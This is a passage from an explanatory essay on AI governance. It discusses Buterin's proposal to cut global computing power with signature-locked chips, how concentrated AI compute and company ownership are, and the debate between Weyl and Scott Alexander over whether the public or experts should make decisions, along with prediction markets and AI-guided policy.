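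Buterin does not think defence will always be enough. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so no country could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running.

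Any one of the three bodies could therefore stop large-scale AI everywhere. This veto is a lot of central power for a programme meant to promote decentralisation, but it does not allow anyone to govern the world in other ways. It would work only if someone built the controls into the chips before the emergency.

### Who owns the computers

A handful of companies already have much of the computing power that such controls would cover. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in its sample of large AI systems, up from 40 per cent in 2019. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The sample covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, so these shares are rough.

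A few people control some of the firms. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the votes at its parent company in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths at Meta.

These companies are further ahead of everyone else than the age of their models suggests, because they also have far more computing power. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Someone who spends $20 a month gets about 66 cents' worth a day, roughly 1/900 of the median researcher's amount. A town could download a model that is only four months out of date and still be unable to run enough copies to compete with a company that runs thousands. Open weights therefore give the town little bargaining power, although they protect it from losing access.

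Concentration is therefore the critics' best-supported premise, but it doesn't settle the argument. It makes a takeover easier because an ambitious government or executive has fewer people to win over, but it also makes regulation easier because inspectors have fewer sites to visit. Governments can still tax these firms, break them up or require them to sell computing power to all customers on equal terms, though the firms can spend more on resisting the longer governments wait.

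Plurality's principles do not always show whom to strengthen. Buterin asks whether billionaires add useful variety to a world run by similar nation states, or stronger states would add it to a world run by billionaires. He thinks most readers will answer according to how they already feel about the two groups. He recommends Plurality as an "intuition pump", a source of ideas to combine with other ways of thinking.

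### Whether the public would decide well

Even if the public gained real power over AI, it might choose worse policies than experts would. Weyl defended public judgement in a 2019 essay, "Why I Am Not a Technocrat", arguing that experts who design formal systems, such as an auction or a voting rule, tend to leave out important facts that only outsiders know. He wanted designers to explain their plans in language ordinary people could understand and criticise, and to change them in response.

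The blogger Scott Alexander replied in "Contra Weyl on Technocracy" (2021) that this rejected too much. A formal rule can restrain powerful people because it is harder to bend than an official's discretion. He also gave the example of the Supreme Court's decision to end school segregation, in which nine highly educated, unelected judges rightly used technical legal arguments to overturn the customs of thousands of communities.

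The example shows that local majorities can be badly wrong and that experts sometimes have to overrule them. But Black parents and their lawyers brought the case, after white majorities had shut them out of most political power, so the judges were listening to the kind of outsider Weyl had in mind. A good system needs protections that a majority cannot vote away and a way for people the experts have overlooked to be heard.

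Suppose 101 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. Their majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, better than an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time. If each person has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time. Adding voters therefore makes the majority more reliable if each voter knows a little, but less reliable if most of them share a mistake. If all 101 get their opinion from the same chatbot, their majority is no more reliable than one person who asked it.

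Buterin complains that Plurality barely distinguishes between better and worse ideas and focuses mainly on combining more perspectives. He would add prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and lose money when they are wrong. To keep rich people from dominating, the organisers could give everyone a subsidy to bet with. He also finds the book's goals modest for an age of rapid technological change. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10 per cent and extend life by two decades, while Buterin wants a future that is thousands of times better than the present.

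Very capable AI would weaken experts' claim to power as well as the public's, because it might forecast better than either. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that citizens vote on what they want and let betting markets decide which policies would achieve it. An AI could take the markets' place. For example, citizens might vote for shorter hospital waits even if taxes rise, and the AI would recommend how to spend the money. If waits were longer two years later, citizens could see that without understanding the AI's calculations.
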